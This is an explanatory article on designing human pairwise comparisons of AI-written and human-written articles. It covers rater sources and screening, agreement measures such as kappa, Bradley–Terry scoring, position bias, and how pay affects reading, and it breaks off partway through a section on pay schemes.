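# Asking people which article is better written: rater pay, written reasons, random order and citation removal in pairwise comparisons

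## What does a choice between two articles measure?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write articles of several thousand words. Researchers often ask people to judge the quality of these articles, usually through pairwise comparison. A rater reads two texts on the same subject and chooses the better one, or declares a tie if the study allows it. The model wrote one of the texts, and the other is often a reference article, an existing text by a human writer. After collecting enough choices, the researchers can report how often raters chose the model's text.

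That number is useful only if the writing decided the choices. A rater can also pick a text because it came first, because it has footnotes, or because the rater is tired and the left-hand text seems good enough. Researchers guard against this with controls, which are parts of a study's design that keep anything other than writing quality from deciding the result. They choose and pay raters carefully, shuffle the order of the texts, sometimes remove the citations, and ask for written reasons.

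A hypothetical study has 100 pairs of encyclopedia articles, with one article in each pair written by a model and the other by a person. Each article is 1,500 words long. Three raters judge each pair, so there are 300 comparisons, each requiring a rater to read 3,000 words. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) similarly compares two Wikipedia-style articles on one topic and allows no ties, but a language model picks the winner.

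### Why people judge, and why they compare

A computer can't mark an article against an answer key, as it can a multiple-choice test. Older automatic measures count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, but two good articles on the Suez Canal may share very few. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed human evaluation in papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. They write that automatic measures work poorly on long texts, for which human judgement is still considered the gold standard. They also found that the share of papers on long texts with any human evaluation is falling, while the use of language models as judges seems to be rising.

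There is a reasonable case for using models as judges. In an experiment in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of research reports. A model judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. Ten pairs is a very small sample, but the result is evidence against the argument that people are better judges because they agree with each other more than a model agrees with them.

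The stronger reason for using people is that a model judge can be consistently biased. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts compared literature reviews by nine AI systems and by human authors. The experts ranked the human drafts first, while a model judge ranked them eighth out of ten and put GPT-5.2, one of the systems that wrote the drafts, at the top. Only the experts' choices revealed this error, which would be especially serious in a study comparing a model's writing with a person's.

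When people score articles out of ten, each person reads the scale differently, as Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) point out in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. A strict rater's 6 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 8, so the worse article can score higher if the strict rater gets the better one. Averaging doesn't fully solve this, because it treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, and raters may not use the scale that way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proved in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that such scales can in certain cases reverse the direction of raters' true preference. In a comparison, the same person reads both texts and only has to put them in order.

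### Thurstone's idea

Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) showed how to turn such choices into a measurement. People are inconsistent, so the same sample of handwriting looks a little better on one occasion and a little worse on another. Each sample makes one impression most often, with others spread around it. Someone comparing two samples picks the one that looks better at the time. The same sample wins nearly every time if the two are far apart in quality, but the variation in impressions often reverses the result if they are close, so the proportion of wins gives the distance between them.

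In Thurstone's simplest version, where every specimen has the same spread, the equation is

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and the unit is the spread of impressions. x₁₂ is the proportion of wins converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. If one specimen wins 70% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.52, so the distance between the two is about 0.74.

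Comparison also cancels some noise. Thurstone noted that a person in a generous mood sees both specimens as a little better than usual, so the difference between them remains. But his theory starts with one person who judges the same pair many times, while most studies have many people who each judge it once. Thurstone thought the theory could safely be extended to groups for practical purposes, unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Raters could be split in this way if some strongly like the style of chatbots and others strongly dislike it.

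Thurstone offered the simple equation for rough work such as the Hillegas scale of English composition, and exam researchers still test pairwise comparison of essays under the name comparative judgement. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had 15 examiners compare 150 essays from English school exams. With nearly 19 judgements of each essay, the resulting scores correlated at 0.74 with the same students' marks on a similar essay, compared with 0.64 for ordinary marks from one examiner per essay. The comparisons took about 568 hours of examiner time per thousand essays, against 149 for ordinary marking.

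The act of comparing may contribute none of the gain from comparative judgement, according to Benton and Gallacher in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018). They took the pairs from a real comparison exercise and, in each pair, counted the essay that had received the higher mark from ordinary markers as the winner. Scores from these simulated comparisons predicted the students' other English results about as well as scores from the real ones. They concluded that the benefit came from having many judgements of each essay and a statistical model to combine them.

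That is a good argument against expecting too much from comparing two texts side by side. It applies only partly to the encyclopedia study, because the markers had training and a shared mark scheme, which raters from a recruitment website lack. It also fits poorly with the results of *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which lawyers recovered an intended quality ranking better by comparing pairs than by using rubrics. Asking which text is better is still the safer question for raters with no common scale.

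### From choices to numbers

Suppose that in the 300 comparisons the model's article wins 195 times, loses 75 times and ties 30 times. The win rate is the share of comparisons a system wins, and researchers usually count each tie as half a win:

win rate = (195 + 0.5 × 30) / 300 = 210 / 300 = 70%

Other ways of counting ties give different win rates. If the researchers exclude ties, the model wins 195 of 270 decisive comparisons, or 72%. If they include ties but don't count them as wins, it wins 65%. Zhao and colleagues counted only decisive comparisons, and the AI systems in their study won 208 of 904 against human drafts on overall usefulness, or 23.0%. Their raters could also answer that both drafts were bad, which a plain win rate doesn't record. To compare two studies, a reader needs to know how each treated ties.

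With one model and one set of reference articles, the win rate is enough. With several models, researchers want them all on one scale, and the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system i a score sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. To go from a win rate p to a score difference, turn the formula round:

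sᵢ − sⱼ = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The Bradley–Terry value of 0.85 is larger than the 0.74 from Thurstone's equation because the two models use slightly different curves and different units. Both models rank the articles in the same order. Chess-style Elo ratings, which often appear on public rankings of language models, use the Bradley–Terry curve with a third unit. On the usual Elo scale, 0.85 is about 147 points.

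The scores allow predictions about pairs that nobody has judged. Suppose a second model beats the same reference articles 60% of the time, which puts it about 0.41 ahead of them. The first model is then about 0.44 ahead of the second and should beat it roughly 61% of the time. This works only if quality can be measured on a single scale. If raters like the first model for its clarity and the second for its detail, the actual result could differ considerably.

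### Agreement and validity

Leave the ties aside and suppose that raters chose the model's article 210 times out of 300. That could happen in several ways.

| How the three raters split | Pairs in study A | Pairs in study B |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose the model | 55 | 34 |
| Two choose the model | 15 | 45 |
| One chooses the model | 15 | 18 |
| None chooses the model | 15 | 3 |
| Win rate | 70% | 70% |
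| Agreement | 80% | 58% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0 |

Agreement is how often two raters who judge the same pair of articles make the same choice. Three raters can be grouped into twos in three ways. All three groups agree when the raters choose the same article, but only one does when they split two to one. Agreement in study A was 80%.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If raters chose the model 70% of the time without regard to which pair was in front of them, two of them would both choose the model in 49% of cases and both choose the reference article in 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

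κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Study A's kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.52. Mei and colleagues found a similar gap between percent agreement and kappa when they checked their own reading of the conference papers. On yes-or-no questions, their helpers matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

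A kappa of zero is not a good reason to discard Study B. Its raters tend to prefer the model's articles, but they don't agree on which of those articles are the good ones. One would expect about these numbers if every model article were better than its partner by the same small amount.

Raters can agree with each other without judging the quality of the writing. Suppose that in the encyclopedia study the model's article has more subheadings in 70 of the 100 pairs, and all three raters skim and choose the article with more subheadings every time. The win rate is 70%, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but the study has only measured which article had more subheadings. The result lacks validity, which is whether a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure, in this case the quality of the writing.

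Zhao and colleagues found that two model judges agreed with each other on overall usefulness 75% of the time, while the judge they had tested against the experts agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models have a shared bias toward smooth prose and tidy formatting.

In exam research, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for a ranking of 564 geography essays by 23 teachers and examiners. Their software used earlier choices to select the next pairs, and later work showed that this adaptive pairing inflates the reported reliability. Benton and Gallacher had scores from both adaptive and random pairing for the same 150 English essays. The reported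 reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairing and 0.72 for random pairing, yet the scores from random pairing better predicted the students' other English results.

### Better at what?

Suppose the model's article on the Suez Canal is better written, moving clearly from the digging to the nationalisation, but gets the opening year wrong. The reference article gives the correct year, 1869, in a dull paragraph. Which article is more useful depends on the reader. A pupil with a history test tomorrow, for example, needs the date. When raters are asked "which do you prefer overall?", each decides privately how much weight to give writing quality, accuracy and usefulness.

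A rater has to combine judgments about many qualities into a single choice. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* cites earlier work that counted 15 qualities relevant to how well a text reasons. The wording of the question can therefore change the result. In a pilot experiment for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), 20 language-technology researchers compared passages from scientific papers with versions that a language model had revised. On a scale where 2 is the strongest preference, they favoured the revised versions by 0.44 for clarity but by only 0.08 for trustworthiness, which is hard to distinguish from no preference. The raters also split on trustworthiness in the way that worried Thurstone, with some clearly favouring the human text and others the model's.

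Some researchers deal with this by asking more than one question. Zhao and colleagues asked five, and the leading AI system depended on the question. GPT-5.2 led on coverage, support for claims and structure, while Sonar Deep Research led on suggestions for future research. Raters in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) judged which of two literary excerpts was better written overall and, in a separate task, which was closer to a particular author's style. For the style question, they also saw a passage by that author.

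If a study doesn't specify what raters should judge, they decide for themselves, and two studies with the same win rate may have measured different things. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers they examined justified the qualities they measured, and only about half included guidelines for raters. For the encyclopedia study, "better written" is the sensible criterion because raters can judge clarity and arrangement from the page. To judge accuracy, they would have to look things up, and a rater who doesn't may mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

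Even with the right question, the answer reflects the judgment of the people who gave it. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes human ratings as products of "a particular reader group and protocol".

### What the controls are for

Unsuitable raters are therefore the first concern. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the most common score from crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied by criterion. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the crowd workers agreed with the experts much less than two model judges did.

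Even suitable raters may not read the articles. Benton and Gallacher's examiners got through about 300 words a minute. At that speed, one comparison in the encyclopedia study takes ten minutes and the whole study takes 50 hours, so anyone paid per comparison has a reason to skim.

A choice can also reflect position bias, a tendency to choose a text because it comes first or sits on a particular side. Suppose raters cannot separate the articles in 60 of the 300 comparisons and always choose the first one. If the model's article always comes first, it wins all 60 instead of the 30 or so it would win by chance, and its win rate rises by ten percentage points.

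Visible sourcing is harder to deal with. In the encyclopedia study, the researchers would blind raters to which text came from the model by removing the names and setting both articles in the same type. But if one article has forty footnotes and the other has none, raters may still be able to tell. Most of the five raters interviewed for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* had guessed, without much certainty, which text involved a model, and the group mentioned the number of references as one clue. Footnotes can also win votes by making an article look well researched.

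The last problem is that a choice alone doesn't show why the rater made it. If article A wins, researchers can't tell whether the rater admired its explanations or disliked a typo in the first line of article B. A rationale, the rater's written reason for a choice, at least gives researchers something to check.

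## Who should do the judging?

The encyclopedia study needs people to make 300 comparisons, each taking about ten minutes. Researchers can recruit them from several places, and the choice affects who takes part and how much the researchers know about them. In at least one large experiment, it also affected which text won.

### Where raters come from

Studies that need many raters quickly tend to hire crowd workers through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which caters to academic research. For example, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, had 420 people from Prolific compare short answers to search queries. Researchers never meet crowd workers and know only what the platform records about them, such as their country, first language and share of past tasks that clients accepted.

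Researchers can read freelancers' profiles and talk to them before hiring them on contract through a market such as Upwork. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five people this way, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, to rank long research reports by AI systems. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so the work suits a contract better than a quick crowd task.

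Data-labelling firms recruit and manage raters for clients. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, lists one such firm, Appen, alongside Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Upwork. Using a firm saves researchers work, but they then depend on it to tell them who the raters were.

Students are easy to recruit, and sometimes they are also the right audience. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), researchers recruited 100 students from one university, all regular users of online question-and-answer sites, to compare AI answers with real ones from such sites. But students may know what the researchers hope to find, especially if they study in the same department.

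Researchers usually recruit teachers and professional writers through personal contacts, writing programmes or Upwork. These raters are fewer and harder to replace than crowd workers, so a study that relies on them often has three or five raters, while a crowd study has hundreds.

### Early warnings about crowds

Two studies in 2021 gave researchers good reason to doubt crowd workers. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to score stories of up to 150 words from 1 to 5. Reddit users wrote some of the stories, and the rest came from GPT-2, a 2019 model that often strayed from its prompt. The two kinds of story got similar scores when workers saw only one kind. Three English teachers also scored the two kinds separately, but they gave the human stories 3.82 for relevance to the prompt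 and GPT-2's stories 2.54.

Many of the workers were barely reading. Mechanical Turk records how long a worker has a task open, which overstates the reading time of someone who opens several tasks at once. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between submissions. One worker with an official average of 360 seconds per story had actually taken 22. Removing everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds eliminated about 42% of the ratings.

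The workers did better when they saw both stories on one screen, scoring the human stories 3.49 for relevance and GPT-2's 2.70. That gap is still smaller than the teachers', but the improvement means the study's worst result applies only partly to pairwise comparison.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five passages each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. Short training sessions raised the GPT-3 figure to 55% at best.

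This is weaker evidence against crowd workers than it looks, because they weren't asked which passage was better. A reader may not know who wrote a recipe but still notice that it leaves out the oven temperature. And if GPT-3's passages were about as good as the human ones, even a rater with excellent judgement could have failed to tell them apart.

Later results are more favorable to crowd raters. In the study by Gienapp and colleagues, raters compared answers of about 250 words on seven questions, including which was better overall. Agreement was low at first, averaging 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The researchers then estimated each rater's competence from how well their choices matched everyone else's. Removing roughly the least competent quarter of raters raised agreement to 0.41.

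Some of that rise is automatic, since removing people who disagree with the majority increases agreement whether they were careless or had unusual taste. The more convincing evidence comes from 30 pairs that had divided the crowd. Three of the researchers judged these pairs and hardly agreed either, with an average alpha of 0.03, so at least some of the crowd's disagreement came from pairs that were close in quality.

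The choice of platform also seems to matter. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, researchers gave survey takers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should tend to disagree with the other, and on the platforms Prolific and Connect they mostly did. On Mechanical Turk, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite in over 96% of the pairs. The abstract appears on the website of Prolific, which competes with Mechanical Turk, so the finding calls for some caution, but it is hard to explain if people were answering carefully.

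### What the screens catch

The most common screen on crowd platforms is the approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. It excludes few workers because clients rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have a rate of 98% or above. When they raised the required rate from 90% to 99% and the required number of approved tasks from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of rushed ratings barely changed. Clark and colleagues required a rate above 95% and still rejected 445 participants, or 18.6%, for explanations that were copied, vague or at odds with their answers.

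Raters can also be screened by language, or by country as a stand-in for it. Karpinska and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers outside English-speaking countries gave the same human-written stories lower scores for coherence and relevance than workers inside them did. Workers can get around a country screen with software that disguises their location. Gienapp and colleagues required raters to have English as their primary language and to live in an English-speaking country.

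Some studies also require a university degree, as a sign that raters can handle long texts. But every requirement of this kind excludes part of the audience. Many people who read English Wikipedia speak another language at home, and the school pupils who use it for homework have no degree. If the concern is whether raters can understand a 1,500-word article, it makes more sense to test that directly.

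Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RANKGEN*, hired mostly English teachers and writers from Upwork to evaluate a system that picks the best of several machine-written continuations of a text. They avoided Mechanical Turk workers, citing both 2021 studies, and excluded computer science researchers because they might favour the system.

Applicants first had to pass a test of 20 pairs. Each pair showed the beginning of a passage with two possible continuations, one real and the other from elsewhere in the same document. The pass mark was 80%, and Krishna and colleagues estimated that people could typically get 90 to 95%. Applicants were paid $10 to take the test. Only about half of those interviewed on Upwork passed, so a good profile was evidently not enough to show that someone could do the task.

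Twenty pairs are enough to screen out almost everyone who guesses, since a guesser has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right, which is the pass mark. A rater who is right 70% of the time on such pairs passes in about 24% of attempts, and one who is right 90% of the time passes in about 96%.

The test also had correct answers, whereas the question "which article is better written?" has none. It checked whether applicants could follow a line of thought from one paragraph to the next, which anyone judging an article must be able to do. An easy way to adapt it for the encyclopedia study would be to show applicants a good article beside a copy with several paragraphs out of order, and ask which is the original.

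Tests for raters become more questionable when passing depends on sharing the researchers' taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which collected judgements on creative writing, required applicants to critique sample texts and justify their views in line with the researchers' rubric. The researchers then kept a pair only if at least two of its three raters preferred the same text. Some of the agreement in the data therefore comes from choosing people who already accept the rubric and discarding the pairs they disagreed on. The calibration of the 16 raters in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) seems safer because it aligned their understanding of four qualities without imposing a single "correct" aesthetic preference.

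A paid trial is a sample of the real job. Gienapp and colleagues had each writer of their human answers complete a paid answer on an example topic before being hired, but their raters had no such trial. In the encyclopedia study, a trial of two or three comparisons would show whether an applicant can read 3,000 words and say something specific about them.

### Experts and general readers on the same texts

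In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had expert and general readers judge the same pairs of texts. The 28 experts were writers from leading American creative writing programmes, and nearly all had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. The 516 general readers came from Prolific. All had college degrees, were native-born residents of the United States or Britain, and had a 100% acceptance rate on the platform.

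The experts also wrote the human texts, which were excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The language models were given the same instructions, which contained 20 samples of the author's work and a description of what should happen in the excerpt.

In the first part of the experiment, three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had only these instructions. In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works.

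This gave 150 pairs with prompted models and 90 with fine-tuned ones. Three experts judged each pair, along with 19 general readers in the first part and 21 in the second. They didn't know which excerpt came from a model, and they couldn't declare a tie. Counting the separate judgements of style, there were 10,920 in total. The results for writing quality were:

| Raters and models | Odds ratio for AI text | Approximate share choosing AI text | Kappa |
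|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Experts, fine-tuned model | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers, fine-tuned model | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If raters choose the AI text 70% of the time, its odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and the odds of the human text are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

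odds ratio = 2.33 / 0.43 ≈ 5.4

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and anything below 1 favours the human text. It is easy to read 5.42 as "raters chose the AI text five times as often", which would be wrong. The human text's odds are the AI text's odds turned upside down, so dividing one by the other squares the AI text's odds. To recover the share p from the odds ratio OR, take the square root first:

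p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

With prompted models, experts preferred the human text by a wide margin, while general readers leaned towards the AI text. With the fine-tuned model, both groups preferred the AI text. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model's text is the least certain of the four results, since its 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.02 corresponds to a range of 52% to 63%.

The results for style were similar. Experts chose the prompted models' excerpts as closer to the author's style only about 29% of the time, and general readers split almost evenly. After fine-tuning, experts chose the models' excerpts 74% of the time and general readers 80%.

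The two parts of the experiment differ in fine-tuning, but the second also has fewer authors and only one of the three models. In an author-by-author comparison, the AI text's share of the writing-quality judgments rose for 24 of the 30 authors. But those figures combine all the raters, and in the second part 21 of the 24 people who judged each pair were general readers, so the figures are weak evidence of whether experts changed their minds about any particular author.

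The models are also old, so the experts' dislike of prompted AI writing may not carry over to newer ones. The general readers' preference has some support elsewhere. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that 131 general readers consistently preferred the AI writing.

### Carelessness or taste?

The general readers' kappas of 0.08 and 0.12 show agreement barely above chance. They may not have been paying attention. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon looked for people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but this check could miss people who skimmed. A pair could contain 900 words, which would take about three minutes to read at the speed of the exam markers in Benton and Gallacher's study.

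Random clicking can't explain the whole result, though, because it pulls the share towards 50%. If a fifth of the general readers had clicked at random in the second part, the others would have had to choose the AI text 75% of the time to produce the overall 70%. The numbers look more like those from study B in the previous section, where raters mostly preferred the model's articles but disagreed on the exceptions.

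Skimming is harder to rule out. A rater who reads only the first two sentences of each text and picks the smoother opening is biased in one direction, which could raise the AI text's share without raising kappa much.

Low agreement between raters also matters less when there are many raters. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in test theory, estimates the reliability, or repeatability, of a group's average from how well its members agree. If kappa is used as the measure of agreement, the average of 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08 has a reliability of about 0.62, not much lower than the figure of about 0.68 for three experts with a kappa of 0.41.

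Karpinska and colleagues looked at disagreement more closely by bringing two of their teachers together to discuss 60 scores on which they had differed most. The teachers first scored the stories again without seeing their earlier scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier score. They then discussed the stories they still disagreed about and reached a consensus on 80% of them. So even professionals make mistakes, although some of the consensus may have come from one teacher deferring to the other.

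Hwang and colleagues found more lasting differences. Two of their experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time. That figure counts a tie against a win as full disagreement, and with half credit for those cases, agreement was 82.9%. The experts also scored some reports on separate qualities, and these scores helped to explain their overall choices. One expert tended to prefer reports that stayed relevant and covered the expected points, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. With only five experts, the details are weak evidence, but disagreement that comes from applying different standards consistently isn't carelessness.

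Researchers can check whether a rater clicked at random or has unusual taste by showing them a few of the same pairs again some days later. A rater who clicked at random will often switch, while one with unusual taste will mostly make the same choices.

### Whose taste counts

The argument for using experts is that they notice more. The teachers noticed that GPT-2's stories weren't coherent, but crowd workers scoring the same stories did not. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon expected good writers to be good readers too, and their experts agreed with each other far more than the general readers did.

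Some of that agreement may come from their training, however. People from similar writing programmes have learned similar standards, and those standards could be only a fashion. The 28 experts were also all between 25 and 35 years old and lived in the United States.

The experts also wrote the human excerpts, which further complicates their judgments. None of them judged their own excerpts, but they did judge those of fellow experts who had worked on the same task. They might have recognised a colleague's style, or liked choices they would have made themselves. Either would bias them towards the human text, so the 27% may slightly understate how good the prompted models were. Neither can explain why the same experts later preferred the fine-tuned model, which makes that result more persuasive.

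One argument for using general readers as judges is that most writing is for them. The researchers describe their Prolific sample as broadly representative of people who buy books. The sample plausibly matches book buyers in education, but reading a 450-word excerpt for money is very different from choosing a novel. General readers and experts may also differ in their judgments because they look for different things. When they explained their choices, general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts talked about voice and imagery.

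A quiz in The New York Times in March 2026 brought this dispute to the public. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text, which Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite as support for their own result. The sample is huge, but the readers chose to take part, and the passages were short. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) suggests that readers would probably still favour human writers in longer texts. An AI also picked the human passages, and the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) says that not all of them were especially good.

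The newspaper's comments on the results gave a sentence from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, "As well ask men what they think of stone", as an example of clunky human writing. A forum post, *hot take problems with ai prose*, called it perhaps the strongest sentence in the quiz. An approval rate or qualifying test would not settle that disagreement, because both sides had clearly read the sentence.

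### Asking Wikipedia's editors

The volunteers who edit Wikipedia are another obvious group of experts on encyclopedia articles, but researchers have seldom asked them. Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*, reviewed research on generating Wikipedia content automatically and found only four studies in which experienced editors did the judging. In one, editors and crowd workers assessed suggestions for new article sections, and their verdicts differed significantly. Both groups considered the language, but the editors also had their own views about which sections an article should have.

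Ten experienced editors judged 20 pairs of full articles for *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024), with two editors for each pair. Both articles in a pair came from AI systems, so the choices don't show how editors would judge AI text against human text. In their comments, editors said the AI articles were less informative than real Wikipedia pages, though one found more depth in the AI articles.

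Experience seems to help people judge this kind of writing. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) describes a trial in which editors could publish or reject machine-written descriptions of articles. The more experienced editors were better at choosing which descriptions to use.

Editors can also influence a comparison without acting as raters. The human texts in *Wiki Live Challenge* are Good Articles, a status that Wikipedia editors give only after reviewing an article against written criteria. Of all the articles created between March and December 2025, the researchers found 304 that had passed, and they used 100 of them. Models are therefore compared with much better writing than Wikipedia's average.

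If editors were the raters in the encyclopedia study, they might recognise the reference article, which would end the blinding. They might also judge its neutrality and sourcing when the question was only about the writing. Individual editors also have no special authority. Reeves and Simperl point out that Wikipedia is a collaboration, so one editor's opinion isn't necessarily worth more than another's.

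Since the study asks which article is better written for ordinary readers, general readers who have passed a reading test are a sensible main group. A smaller group of editors or writing teachers could judge the same pairs, as long as the researchers report the two win rates separately, because the mix of judges can change which side wins. In the experiment with prompted models, the combined share choosing the AI text would have been about 53% with the 3 experts and 19 general readers who judged each pair, but about 42% with equal numbers of experts and general readers.

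## What does pay change?

General readers on recruitment platforms mostly take part for the money, so the way a study pays them can affect how they read. Researchers usually pay a flat fee per pair or an hourly rate, and sometimes add a bonus. A flat fee rewards speed, because raters who finish each pair sooner earn more per hour. Hourly pay removes that reward, but researchers then have to trust raters to spend the time reading. A bonus rewards whatever the researchers check, which may not be good judgement.

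### The hourly rate behind a flat fee

The examiners in Benton and Gallacher's study managed about 300 words a minute, but they had long practice, so 240 is a safer assumption for general readers. At that speed, the 3,000 words of one comparison in the encyclopedia study take 12.5 minutes. With another 3 minutes to write a rationale, one comparison takes 15.5 minutes, and

hourly pay = fee per pair × 60 / 15.5

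A fee of $1 a pair works out at about $3.90 an hour, though it may look normal on a site full of small tasks. To pay $16 an hour, the researchers would have to offer about $4.10 a pair. But a rater who skims both openings, writes one vague sentence and finishes in four minutes would earn $15 an hour from the $1 fee.

| Fee per pair | Hourly pay for reading everything | Hourly pay for skimming | Cost of 300 comparisons |
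|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $3.90 | $15 | $300 |
| $4.13 | $16 | $62 | $1,240 |
| $7.50 | $29 | $113 | $2,250 |

A higher flat fee raises hourly pay for raters who read the articles, but it raises hourly pay for skimmers by more dollars. A flat fee also pays slow readers less per hour than fast ones. Someone who reads 180 words a minute needs almost 20 minutes for a pair and earns under $13 an hour from the $4.13 fee.

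An hourly rate in a paper may be a flat fee based on estimated time. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, aimed to pay Mechanical Turk workers $15 an hour for a survey. They estimated how long it would take and paid everyone $2.50. Such a fee is fair only if the time estimate is accurate. Asking workers how long they took is a poor way to estimate the time. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers overestimated it by 38%. Timing a few raters in a pilot is better.

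### What studies have paid

When a paper does report pay, the fee is hard to interpret without the length of the texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid raters $75 to judge the writing quality of ten pairs of literary excerpts, or $7.50 a pair. Each excerpt had 200 to 450 words, and raters explained each choice in two to five sentences. They paid $100 for ten judgements of style, which also required reading a passage by the original author.

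Three Upwork freelancers also earned $7.50 a pair in a test of AI stories built largely from fragments of human writing. Each received $150 for comparing 20 pairs of stories and rating them on five qualities. The target length was 500 words per story.

The Upwork teachers and writers who judged continuations of a passage earned much less per pair. They were paid $1 a pair, plus $10 after 100 pairs, and had to pass a 20-pair test first. For each pair, they read an opening of 200 to 250 words and two continuations of 80 to 100 words, then explained their choice in one to three sentences.

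The table below converts these fees to hourly pay, again assuming 240 words a minute and 3 minutes for the ratings or reasons.

| Task | Words per comparison | Pay per comparison | Estimated hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of literary excerpts | 400–900 | $7.50 | $67–96 |
| Style of literary excerpts | 600–1,350 | $10.00 | $70–109 |
| Stories built from fragments | about 1,000 | $7.50 | $63 |
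| Continuations of a passage | 360–450 | $1.10 with bonus | $14–15 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 3,000 | $7.50 | $29 |

The hourly figures for the literary excerpts are probably overestimates. Raters had to support their reasons with snippets from the texts, which takes longer than writing "B flows better", and careful readers may reread passages. If a pair takes 15 minutes, $7.50 comes to $30 an hour. Even so, a researcher who paid the same $7.50 for a pair of encyclopedia articles would be asking raters to read about three times as much for the money.

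Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, paid 428 people on Prolific $16 an hour, though these raters compared interactive screens with chatbot answers and did not judge articles. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues also paid people by the hour to compare answers for WebGPT, a 2021 model that searched the web before answering. Each comparison took about ten minutes, partly because raters could check individual claims against the answer's references.

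### Paying for time

The best direct test of hourly pay comes from astronomy. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers graphs of stars' brightness and asked them to mark dips that might mean a planet had passed in front of a star. The researchers had added simulated planets to some graphs, so they knew many of the right answers.

They assigned 356 workers at random to three pay schemes and set the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar.

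| Pay scheme | Average hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Share of marks that were correct | Share of planet dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per minute | $4.80 | 34.7 | 71% | 50% |
| Per graph | $5.58 | 21.4 | 66% | 45% |
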